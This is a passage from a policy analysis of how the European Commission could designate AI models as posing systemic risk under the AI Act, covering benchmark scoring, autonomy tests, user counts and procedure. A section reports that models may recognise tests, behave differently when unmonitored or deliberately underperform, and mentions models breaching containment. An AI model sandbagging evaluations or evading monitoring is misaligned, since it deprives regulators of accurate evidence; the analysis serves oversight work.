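The next step is to standardise each column by subtracting the benchmark's average from every result and dividing by a measure of how widely the results vary. Each result then shows how far a model is above or below the average model in the table, so benchmarks that use different scales can be compared.

Principal components analysis then finds the weighted combination of the four columns along which the models differ most. This combination is the first principal component. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. In their example it accounts for 69% of the variation among the models. A new model's score is

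Score = sum over the benchmarks of p × (x − m) / s

where x is the model's result on a benchmark, m is the average result, s is the measure of variation and p is the benchmark's weight in the first component. The values of m, s and p stay fixed between updates, so the formula reduces to simple arithmetic. With each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, it becomes:

Score = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

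Here a, b, c and d stand for the model's results on the four benchmarks, in the order of the list above.

The 33 models have an average score of zero, and a perfect result on all four benchmarks gives 4.90. To set a threshold, the regulator picks a model it considers borderline. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Two invented models show how the formula works.

| Benchmark | Coefficient | Model A's result | Contribution | Model B's result | Contribution |
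|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.75 | 1.95 | 0.65 | 1.69 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.55 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 1.31 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 1.04 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| **Score** | | | **1.66** | | **0.47** |

Model A exceeds 0.99 and would count as having high-impact capabilities. Model B would not.

To save money, the proposal applies the benchmarks in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is eliminated. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass these stages take the remaining, more expensive tests and receive a full score. Model B scores exactly at all three cut-offs, so it reaches the last stage and fails there. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the percentages as illustrations that a regulator should adapt.

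They recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and test instructions every six months. They also recommend dropping a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of its maximum, because it can then no longer separate them. In May 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval had reached this point. Leading models have since largely solved many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025, so the Commission could reuse the method today but not this set of tests or this threshold.

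The threshold depends on the choice of reference model, which is a policy decision that cannot be made statistically. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their use of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. An early version of o1 scores 2.79 in their table, and if it were the reference model, Model A would also fail.

The ranking is fairly stable. Hobbhahn and colleagues removed each benchmark in turn and compared the new ranking with the original, using a statistic that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The values ranged from 0.91 to 0.93. The verdict could still change for models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and a small change in the test conditions could reverse their order.

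Some of the underlying data are also poor, as the researchers acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it repeatedly reached its token limit before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, is listed as scoring 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, against 48% for GPT-4o. The 73% is hard to believe, and may be a statistical estimate that the researchers used to fill in a missing result. The example shows that the calculation works, but the Commission could not base a decision on these numbers.

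### What the score leaves out

None of the four benchmarks in the formula tests autonomy. Each consists of self-contained questions or short exercises, and a model can get a perfect score without using a tool or recovering from a mistake. Hobbhahn and colleagues want at least one test of agents in the full set. They propose SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes problems in existing software, and MLE-bench, in which it carries out machine-learning projects. They suggest smaller versions of both to limit the cost, but the worked example includes neither.

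For these two tests, they recommend simple scaffolding with three tools, for running system commands, running Python programs and editing files. They see no need for the best possible scaffolding, because the aim is to compare models, not to find the limit of what each can do. Their set-up would suit a like-for-like comparison under point (e).

Even if the formula included the agent tests, a single score could miss a highly autonomous model. The four benchmarks in the example have nearly equal weight after standardisation. If that held for six, the two agent tests would together contribute about a third of the total. A model that trailed the reference model by 15 percentage points on each of the four original benchmarks and led it by 20 points on both agent tests would still have a simple average about three points lower.

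The Commission could give the agent tests more weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues allow for this in a simplified version of their method, in which the regulator may set the weights according to how important it thinks each benchmark is. But a provider could then challenge the weights. Reporting autonomy separately would be easier to defend, since the annex lists several matters for the Commission to consider and does not require a total.

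Burden and colleagues offer a method that gives each test question a difficulty level for every ability it requires. A question might need a little searching but a lot of logical reasoning. For each ability, the evaluator finds the level at which the model succeeds half the time, excluding questions that are more demanding in some other respect so that a failure reflects the ability under test. The result is a profile with a level for each ability instead of a single score.

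The existing set contains more than 16,000 questions from earlier benchmarks, and a language model assigned their levels by following written rules. Evaluators can also tie the levels to human performance, so that level 3, for example, means that about one person in 1,000 could solve the question. The Commission could then describe a model's ability in terms a court could follow, without comparing it to other models.

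Burden and colleagues selected four abilities. One of them, learning and abstraction, covers learning from examples and instructions, so it matches part of adaptability. They left out "planning and sequential decision-making and acting", the ability on their longer list closest to autonomy. An evaluator working on point (e) would need to add it.

### Current measures of autonomy

The best-known direct measure is the time horizon, developed by the research organisation METR. METR tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with 50% reliability. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself needs. Vanschoren reported in 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months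 since 2019. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

In a designation decision, the Commission could use time horizons to compare a candidate with the leading model. If the candidate had a horizon of four hours and the leading model one of sixteen, the candidate would be two doublings behind, or roughly fourteen months at the pace Vanschoren reported. The Commission could then consider whether a gap of that size still counts as equivalence. However, the 50% success rate used in the measure is far below what most employers would accept from unsupervised work, and a long horizon on software tasks may not carry over to other work. Longer tasks also cost more to prepare, because professionals have to be paid to complete them for comparison.

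Agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified provide narrower but clearer evidence, because each task has a definite end and an automatic check determines whether the agent succeeded. A strong result under common scaffolding would show that a model can complete a bounded technical task without help, but it would show much less about open-ended work, where an agent must decide what to do next over days or weeks.

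Gardhouse and colleagues describe an informal test of such work, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. The model found suppliers and managed stock, but sold goods below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, a newer version did much better in Anthropic's offices with improved oversight tools and a second AI agent as its manager. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same set-up lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. This suggests that autonomy measured in one setting may not hold in another, even with the same model and scaffolding. The Commission would be wise to use several tests from different fields.

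Tests on government cyber ranges are closer to the harms the Act is meant to prevent. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which evaluators can watch an agent try to break in. According to Vanschoren, cybersecurity is already a fairly mature field of safety testing, with benchmarks for attacks a model carries out on its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed Inspect, one of the available testing frameworks.

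Taking over a realistic network without human help would be strong evidence under point (e), because the model has to plan, use tools and recover from failures over many steps. If a smaller model did this when otherwise only the leading models could, it would match them on a dangerous ability. The cost of each attempt would be relevant to scalability, because it indicates how many attempts an attacker could afford. But evaluators may switch off a model's safeguards or leave the network undefended. Success then shows that the model has the ability in favourable conditions, but does not predict how often real attacks would succeed.

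The European Commission has invited bids for technical help, including safety and security evaluations of agents, so the AI Office may be able to commission such tests itself.

Vanschoren would supplement capability tests with safety benchmarks, which test whether a model tends to produce harmful results. The study argues that a model well below the state of the art can still help with a cyberattack, so either kind of evidence should be able to count towards classification. It proposes a low-cost first screening of all general-purpose models, including tests for manipulation and loss of control, followed by more rigorous tests of models that raise concerns. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but some of it fits the annex poorly, because point (e) refers to evaluations "of capabilities" and the list of criteria is probably closed. A tendency to deceive users is not a capability in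 the way that being able to break into a network is. Vanschoren also considers the tests for loss of control to be at an early stage.

### Weak results and models that recognise tests

A provider that wants to avoid designation has a reason to make its model look weaker. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The provider could train the model to do badly, either on all the benchmarks or on the one that would lower its total score most. Or it could leave the model unchanged and test it carelessly, for example with poor scaffolding. They consider careless testing unlikely for question-and-answer benchmarks, where the instructions leave little freedom, but easier for tests of agents. A provider could therefore weaken evidence about autonomy more easily than evidence from question-and-answer benchmarks.

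Their staged procedure could make this problem worse. If missing either of the second-stage cut-offs is enough to end the assessment, lowering Model A's GPQA-diamond result from 55% to 39% would end it. The model's full score would still be about 1.14, above the threshold of 0.99, but nobody would calculate it. The cut-offs are reasonable for avoiding unnecessary tests of weak models, but much less suitable when the Commission already suspects a particular model, as it would before a designation. In that case, it should run every test.

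Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter most providers from understating their models' abilities, since customers also look at benchmark results. They would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect violations. Regulators could also keep some questions secret. If the regulator gets much better results with the method that a provider claims to have used, the regulator's results should count. Regulators could also check the provider's advertising, because a company cannot easily promote its model as an expert software agent while submitting evidence that it can barely edit a file.

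A test can also understate a model's ability without anyone intending it, as DeepSeek-R1's place near the bottom of the table shows. A strong result on questions the model has not seen before proves that it has the ability, but a weak result proves only that the test did not bring the ability out. The Commission should therefore give more weight to strong results than to weak ones, and ask how hard the evaluators tried to draw out a model's abilities before it accepts that the model lacks autonomy.

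A newer difficulty is that models can recognise tests and may behave better in them than in ordinary use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research indicating that agents may follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they do not.

Recognising a test affects evidence of a model's ability less, as long as the model still performs as well as it can. If it deliberately did worse, the result would understate its ability, as careless testing by a provider would, and evaluators might not notice.

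Evaluators can reduce this problem by presenting the same task in several ways and using the best result. They can also look at what a model does outside tests. Vanschoren recommends red-teaming, in which experts search for failures without a fixed list of questions, and continued monitoring after release. For a model already on the market, records of work it has completed for customers may be the most convincing evidence of autonomy, if the Commission can obtain them and separate the model's contribution from the surrounding software's.

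## Can a model be designated because many people use it?

Two of the seven criteria concern how widely people use a model. Point (f) covers a model's impact on the EU market due to its reach, and point (g) covers its number of registered end-users. The Commission could probably designate a model mainly because of its reach. However, it is doubtful that the resulting duties would do much about the harms that wide use causes. The Act also has no routine system for collecting user numbers.

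### What points (f) and (g) count

A model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU, but this presumption satisfies only point (f) of Annex XIII. The Commission must still conclude that the model's overall impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models. If the model is available to fewer than 10,000 such users, the Commission can still find that it has a high market impact, but must prove it.

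The wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu is "made available to", not "used by". A cloud company that adds a model to its catalogue makes it available to all its business customers at once. Read literally, the presumption could cover almost any model on a large cloud platform from its first day there, and would then be weak evidence of the model's impact. A narrower reading would count only businesses that have signed up for the model. Under either reading, the Commission would be wise to gather evidence of actual use, because it needs that evidence for the wider conclusion about impact.

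The Act doesn't define "registered business user". A bank with 50,000 employees and a self-employed translator might each count as one user. Businesses that download a model's weights without registering may not count, so a popular open model could have a large impact but no registered users. The Commission would then have to show the impact without relying on the presumption.

Point (g) contains no threshold, and unlike point (f), it does not mention the EU. The Commission would have to explain why it considers a number of users high, most naturally by comparing it with the numbers for the leading models.

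### Whether reach alone is enough

Under Recital 111, a model can be classified as posing systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach. Recital 110 supports this by stating that systemic risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach". On this reading, a model with modest capabilities can be classified as posing systemic risk because millions of people depend on it.

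The opposing argument starts from Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. The definition mentions reach only as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the market. On this reading, reach can make a risk larger, but the risk has to come from the capabilities.

The better view is that a model's reach can be enough for the Commission to designate it. The recital alone could not override the definition in Article 3(65), because only the articles have legal force. But Article 51 is as binding as the definition, and it allows the Commission to designate a model for an equivalent "impact". A court would have to reconcile the two articles, and could use the recital to help it do so.

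Even if the Commission can designate a model because many people use it, doing so might not achieve much. A designated provider must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which Article 3(65) limits to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose the Commission designates an older model because 30 million people use it, and its main concern is that the model's answers favour one side in politics. The provider could accept the designation but argue that political bias is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so there is no systemic risk to mitigate. Its other duties would still apply, but they would not necessarily reduce the bias.

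The reply would probably succeed on the strict reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues reluctantly accept. They reject a broader reading that would also cover risks from capabilities older models share, such as writing text, because the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as more specialised.

They nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination can be a systemic risk, partly because companies deploy the most advanced models more widely and users trust them more. This reasoning works for a leading model with many users, but much less well for a widely used older model, the kind that a reach criterion would add to the class. The researchers see only "a narrow road" to recognizing false statements by AI models as a systemic risk, since newer models tend to make fewer of them.

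### How wide use could cause harm

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, meaning that they give it an input and it responds. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose programs send requests to the model, but not people who read an article without knowing that AI wrote it. If such indirect exposure counted, every major model would reach every internet user, and the number would be useless to a regulator.

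Their main concern is bias. A chatbot influences what information its users see and how it is framed, which may gradually affect what they believe. A model might argue against AI regulation whenever someone raises it, reinforce gender stereotypes in stories, favour American cultural norms, or give misleading answers about climate change. Each conversation has little effect, but the effects add up when millions of people use the same model.

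The number of users matters because it multiplies a model's effects. If a biased model changes the opinion of one user in a thousand on some political question, it changes 20 opinions among 20,000 users and 20,000 among 20 million. The changes also tend to go in the same direction because all the users talk to the same model, whereas the biases of many different newspapers or advisers would partly cancel out.

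The study rates these risks as less severe but much more certain than those from the most capable models. It concludes that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that people already use AI models so widely that the risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now". Experts still disagree about how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon. Because the risks from reach arise from ordinary use, a provider also cannot prevent them by blocking malicious users.

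The argument is plausible, but Röttger and colleagues support it with hypothetical examples and do not measure how much any model has changed public opinion. To designate a model, the Commission would need evidence about its biases as well as its number of users, because a large number of users shows how far a harm could spread but not whether the model causes one.

The study also uses the third draft of the Code of Practice to consider whether the duties that follow classification would address such harms. Red-teaming and the protection of model weights are mainly relevant to dangerous capabilities. The general duties to assess and document risks could cover bias just as well, although the draft gave reach little prominence. The final code has a similar emphasis. According to Hacker and colleagues, it specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;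 loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is close to the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe. Providers must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but the code is less clear about what this requires. If the Commission designated a model for its reach, the provider could spend much of its effort on dangers that the model hardly poses.

### How to count a model's users

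Röttger and colleagues propose different measures for the two main ways of using a model. The first way is through a user interface, such as a chatbot's website or app. The company that runs the interface can count the registered users who send more than a set number of requests to a particular model in a given period, such as a month. If the interface doesn't require an account, the company can count IP addresses instead, which is slightly less accurate because one person may use several.

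The second is an application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another. For API access, the study would count the customers who make more than a set number of requests to the model. Counting access keys would be worse, because a customer can have many keys and a key is not tied to one model. The total number of requests would also mislead, because one customer can send many.

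The minimum number of requests should be higher than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The researchers do not propose an exact figure.

A count of API customers may be far lower than the number of people who use a model. A developer who builds an app on the model appears as one customer, even if a million people use the app, because the company that offers the API cannot see those people.

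The study rejects downloads, social media mentions, search volume, academic citations and news coverage as public indicators of use. None of them shows how many people in the EU use a model in a given month, or when that number falls below a threshold, and companies could manipulate some of them. Downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, measure interest more than use, since one download may serve nobody or a whole country's civil service.

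Surveys would not require companies to cooperate, but the Act covers models, and most people know only the name of the product. A person can report using ChatGPT without knowing which version of which model produced the answers. The regulator would also have to survey a large sample in the EU's member states repeatedly, because a model's popularity can change quickly.

### An example with three ways of using one model

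Suppose a developer offers a model through its own chatbot, which two million people in the EU use in a given month. A cloud reseller also offers the model to 8,001 business customers. In each of 8,000 of these firms, one programmer sends requests to the model directly and does not use it in any other way. The remaining customer has built a study app on the model that 1.5 million people use. Of these, 300,000 also use the chatbot.

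The number of people who use the model directly is therefore:

2,000,000 + 1,500,000 − 300,000 + 8,000 = 3,208,000

The regulator's total depends on which companies report their figures.

| Companies that report | Reported total | Difference from the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 2,000,000 | 38% too low |
| Developer and reseller | 2,008,001 | 37% too low |
| Developer, reseller and app company | 3,508,001 | 9% too high |

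The reseller's report adds almost nothing, because the reseller counts the app company as one customer. Adding the app company's report corrects the large undercount but causes a smaller overcount, because it includes the 300,000 people the developer has already counted. The app company is also counted once as an API customer.

Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible overall, but its size depends on how many people use more than one product. If half of the app's users also used the chatbot, the combined total would be 27% too high. An error of that size would not matter for a model with 50 million users and a threshold of five million, but it could put a model over the threshold when its true number of users is just below it.

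Double counting could also affect the presumption in point (f). Suppose the reseller's 8,001 customers are all EU businesses and 2,500 EU businesses have accounts for the developer's chatbot. Adding the two figures gives 10,501 business users, enough to trigger the presumption. But if 600 firms appear on both lists, the correct number is 9,901 and the presumption does not apply. If the reseller instead had 60,000 business customers who could start using the model at any time, the presumption would apply on the literal reading of "made available", regardless of any overlap.

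### The proposal for monthly reports

Röttger and colleagues would require every organisation that gives people access to a model to report its monthly user numbers, whether or not it developed the model. The requirement would cover open and closed models and both public and private services, but not people who run a model only for themselves. The regulator would add up the figures for each model and compare the total with a threshold.

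Small organisations would not have to report. The researchers expect a reasonable reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of organisations to report. The threshold for treating a model's reach as relevant to systemic risk would be much higher, probably in the millions. They suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold, because little is known about how many people in the EU use each model.

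The proposal is practical, since most of these companies probably track their users already. Its legal basis is less certain, and Röttger and colleagues expressly leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports. They call anyone who offers access to a model a "model provider", but under the Act many of these companies would be the provider's customers or resellers. Without the reports, the Commission would depend largely on figures from the model's own provider, which may not know how many people use other companies' products.

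The researchers also have reservations about using reach at all. Doing so would extend the Act's strictest rules for models to less capable ones, burden more companies, and could distract from what some people regard as the most serious risks. An emphasis on bias could make the law more controversial in countries that see bias as a political or social matter rather than a technical safety problem. The regulator would need experts on social effects as well as on dangerous capabilities, which could strain its limited staff. The researchers do not weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

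### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already bases extra duties on reach. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, the first such designation of an AI chatbot.

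The decision depended on a user count that OpenAI had to publish. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, under rules set out in the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). ChatGPT averaged 159 million monthly users there over the six months to March 2026, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The average rose to about 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

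These figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's search features. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the 159.1 million as only a portion of ChatGPT's users in the EU, because the chatbot often answers without searching the web. The companies also count the users themselves. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the Commission publishes their numbers without endorsing their method.

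The DSA counts "active recipients", a broader group than the registered users in Annex XIII. Someone who opens a page and leaves immediately can be an active recipient without having an account, as DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* explains. A company must count someone who uses both its website and its app only once. But the law neither requires nor allows it to track people to avoid double counting, according to Lewis Silkin's *Deadline day is tomorrow for the DSA user reporting requirement*. The DSA therefore allows some error in the count to protect privacy, and anyone designing a reporting system for AI models would face the same choice between accuracy and privacy.

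OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce systemic risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' well-being, as well as those relating to illegal content. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that OpenAI must also undergo annual independent audits, set up an independent compliance function and disclose data to regulators. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that outside researchers can request data and that OpenAI must publish a repository of its advertisements. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

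Several of these duties fit the threat described by Röttger and colleagues better than the AI Act's duties do. The DSA lists effects on elections and fundamental rights as risks in themselves, and as Hacker and colleagues point out, it does not limit systemic risk to the most advanced services. OpenAI therefore could not defend a biased answer about an election by arguing that an older chatbot would have been equally biased.

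The DSA regulates services because it is a law about intermediaries, companies that connect people with information, goods or other people. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a question, and called it a "hybrid service" because it does other things too. The Commission had to classify the service, not the GPT model inside it. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as xAI's chatbot Grok is.

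This focus on the service leaves gaps. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the risk assessment might still cover the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine. The designation also does not extend to other companies' apps that use the same GPT model, but it continues to apply if OpenAI replaces the model inside ChatGPT. A designation under Annex XIII would instead cover the original model in every product that used it, and would not automatically cover a new model.

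The Commission therefore could not simply reuse the DSA figure under point (g). The figure leaves out people who only chat, includes people without accounts, and does not show which model each person used. OpenAI warns that it calculated the figure solely for the DSA and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes.

The two laws also overlap. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests that when a very large platform or search engine contains an AI model, complying with the DSA should normally count as complying with the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues warn that this can work only if companies assess the risks of the model and the service together. The overlap also weakens the case for using Annex XIII against a model whose users are mostly on one very large service. The case is stronger for a model that many smaller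 products share. If 40 apps with two million users each ran on the same model, the model could reach up to 80 million people while every app stayed far below the DSA's threshold.

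## How would a designation proceed, from first suspicion to court?

A designation under Annex XIII would usually start with less evidence than the Commission had about ChatGPT. The AI Act spreads the procedure across several articles. Article 52 covers the decision and what follows it, while Articles 90 to 92 cover warnings from the scientific panel, requests for information and tests of the model.

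### Two powers to designate a model

Article 52 contains two easily confused powers to designate a model. Article 52(1) covers models that providers should have reported but did not, and Article 52(4) covers designation under Annex XIII. The table compares the two, using the text published by the European Commission.

| | Article 52(1) | Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A provider fails to report a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations | A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations performs unusually well as an agent |
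| What the Commission must establish | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above the compute threshold | Equivalent capabilities or impact, in light of Annex XIII |
| When the extra duties begin | When the model meets the condition, even before a decision | When the Commission informs the provider of its decision |
| Has the provider broken the Act? | Probably, by failing to notify | Not necessarily |
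| Can the provider request reassessment under Article 52(5)? | No | Yes, after six months |

Article 52(1) is better read as allowing the Commission to designate an unreported model only if it has high-impact capabilities. The sentence on unreported models refers to models "presenting systemic risks" and does not repeat the capability requirement, so read alone it could let the Commission designate almost any risky model without considering Annex XIII. But the rest of Article 52(1) concerns only models with high-impact capabilities, and the wider reading would leave Article 52(4) with little purpose.

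Some models could fall under both powers. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations appears to match the best models available. The Commission could designate it under Article 52(1) and add that, even if its capabilities fall slightly short of the best, they are equivalent for the purposes of Article 52(4). The choice matters to the provider because only the Article 52(1) finding would mean that it had been neglecting its duties before the decision.

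### How a suspicion reaches the AI Office

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative, and Article 52 does not restrict the sources it may use. A published benchmark result, a serious incident or a news report could be enough to start an inquiry. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider, and their complaints may contain useful facts about how the model behaves.

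The scientific panel is the only outside body whose warnings Article 52 mentions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its rules. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and each EU country should have between one and three nationals on the panel if suitable candidates apply, and nationals of these countries must make up at least four-fifths of it. Members cannot be employees of AI providers or have contracts with them that could affect their independence, and the panel's secretariat publishes members' declarations of interest.

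The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel met on 23 November 2026, for the first time in person. The panel also contributes to the AI Office's own investigations. After a special meeting on 9 October, it supplied questions for the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

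### What a qualified alert requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. The alert must name a contact point at the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. At this stage, the panel does not have to prove that the Commission should designate the model.

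Any of the panel's members can begin preparing an alert, and three of them can request a hearing with outside parties to collect evidence. Issuing the alert requires a simple majority of all members, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The panel could make this easier by including a silence procedure in its rules of procedure, under which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so it appears that they are not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

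The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. If it decides on none of these, it must close the alert. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks do not start until it receives them. Before acting, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the national governments.

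This deadline applies to the first response. The Act sets no time limit for a designation, and the Commission could still designate a model on its own initiative after closing an alert about it.

### The mismatch between Articles 52 and 90

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert under Article 90(1)(a), which concerns a concrete risk. Article 52(4) does not mention Article 90(1)(b), even though that ground concerns classification.

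This could be deliberate. A model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(b) only after a Commission decision, so until then it can meet only the condition in Article 51(1)(a), high-impact capabilities. On this reading, an alert under Article 90(1)(b) is about an unreported model, and the Commission should respond under Article 52(1). An alert about a concrete risk would be the right first step towards designation under Annex XIII.

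It could also be a drafting mistake. *Recital 163* describes the second ground more broadly, as a suspicion that a model meets criteria that "would lead to" classification, which naturally covers the criteria in Annex XIII. The Act also contains at least one similar slip. Article 91(3) refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but that paragraph sets out the experts' qualifications, and the panel's implementing regulation refers to Article 68(3) instead.

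The mismatch hardly limits the Commission's power. If the panel issued an alert on classification alone, the Commission could study it and designate the model on its own initiative. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) also assumes that an alert can lead to designation, and does not distinguish between the grounds. The panel could avoid the argument by citing both grounds whenever the facts support them. However, it would struggle to identify a concrete risk if nothing had yet gone wrong and its only concern was that a small model had become nearly as autonomous as the leading ones.

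### Obtaining information about a model

The mismatch matters more during the investigation, because the Commission's powers are poorly suited to a model whose status is still in doubt. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation a provider must keep and any other information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

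This power is weakest when the Commission wants information about autonomy or user numbers. A provider whose model is not classified as posing systemic risk has no duty to record either, so there is no compliance to assess. The Commission could reply that it is checking whether the provider should have notified it. That would justify requesting evaluation results, because a provider must report a model with high-impact capabilities. It would only weakly justify requesting user numbers, because no number of users triggers the duty to notify.

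The scientific panel offers another legal basis for requesting information from a provider. It can ask the Commission to request what it needs for its own tasks, which include advising on how to classify models. A rapporteur, the member who leads work on the task, must make the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the panel cannot do the work without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to accept or refuse. The panel could obtain user numbers this way, but not on its own, because both the appointment of a rapporteur and the request to the provider depend on the Commission.

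A qualified alert gives the Commission a broader basis for investigating. After an alert on either ground, Article 90(2) allows it to use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". If the panel suspects that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, the matter to assess is its classification. Article 90(2) would add very little if each power's own conditions still applied, though a provider might argue that they do. An alert may therefore be most useful for getting evidence, since the Commission can designate a model without one.

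### Testing the model

The AI Office faces the same difficulty with evaluations. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may evaluate a model either to check compliance when the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of models "with systemic risk". A candidate for designation is not yet classed as a model with systemic risk, so to evaluate one, the AI Office would have to rely on an alert and Article 90(2), or argue that it was checking compliance with the duty to notify.

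Evaluators may not need these powers if the model is already on the market, because they can buy access like any other customer, or download the model if its provider has published the weights. The powers matter more for testing unreleased versions, for testing a model without its safeguards, and for finding out how much of an agent's performance comes from the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules that have applied since August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as the same access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and train a later version on them.

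The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, including members of the scientific panel, whom it can appoint without a separate selection procedure. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with this or another provider during at least the previous 12 months. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert's independence.

### Whether the provider can respond before the decision

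A provider that notifies the Commission of a model can argue at the same time that the model poses no systemic risk. Article 52(4) contains no equivalent opportunity for a provider facing designation under Annex XIII. This is odd because that provider has less reason to expect the extra duties and may not know that the Commission is considering its model.

The 2026 implementing regulation does not fill the gap. It gives a provider access to the Commission's file and at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, but only when the Commission is considering a fine.

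General EU law supplies most of the missing procedure. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. A designation is such a measure, since it imposes costly duties on one named company. Article 94 of the AI Act also gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which normally include at least ten working days to respond. The Commission would therefore have to tell the provider what it intends to do and why, and consider the reply.

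These rights guarantee the provider a chance to comment on the Commission's case, but unlike Article 52(2), they do not create a separate exception for models that pose no systemic risk. However, under Article 52(4) the Commission has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, whereas a provider that relies on Article 52(2) has to prove its own claim.

The Commission's designation of Amazon's online shop under the Digital Services Act shows how such an exchange can work. According to the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the Commission sent Amazon its preliminary findings on 22 February 2023, received the company's observations on 15 March and issued its decision on 25 April. The exchange took about two months, but Amazon did not dispute that it had enough users to qualify. A provider contesting an evaluation of its model's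 autonomy would reasonably need more than three weeks to repeat the tests.

### The public list and reassessment

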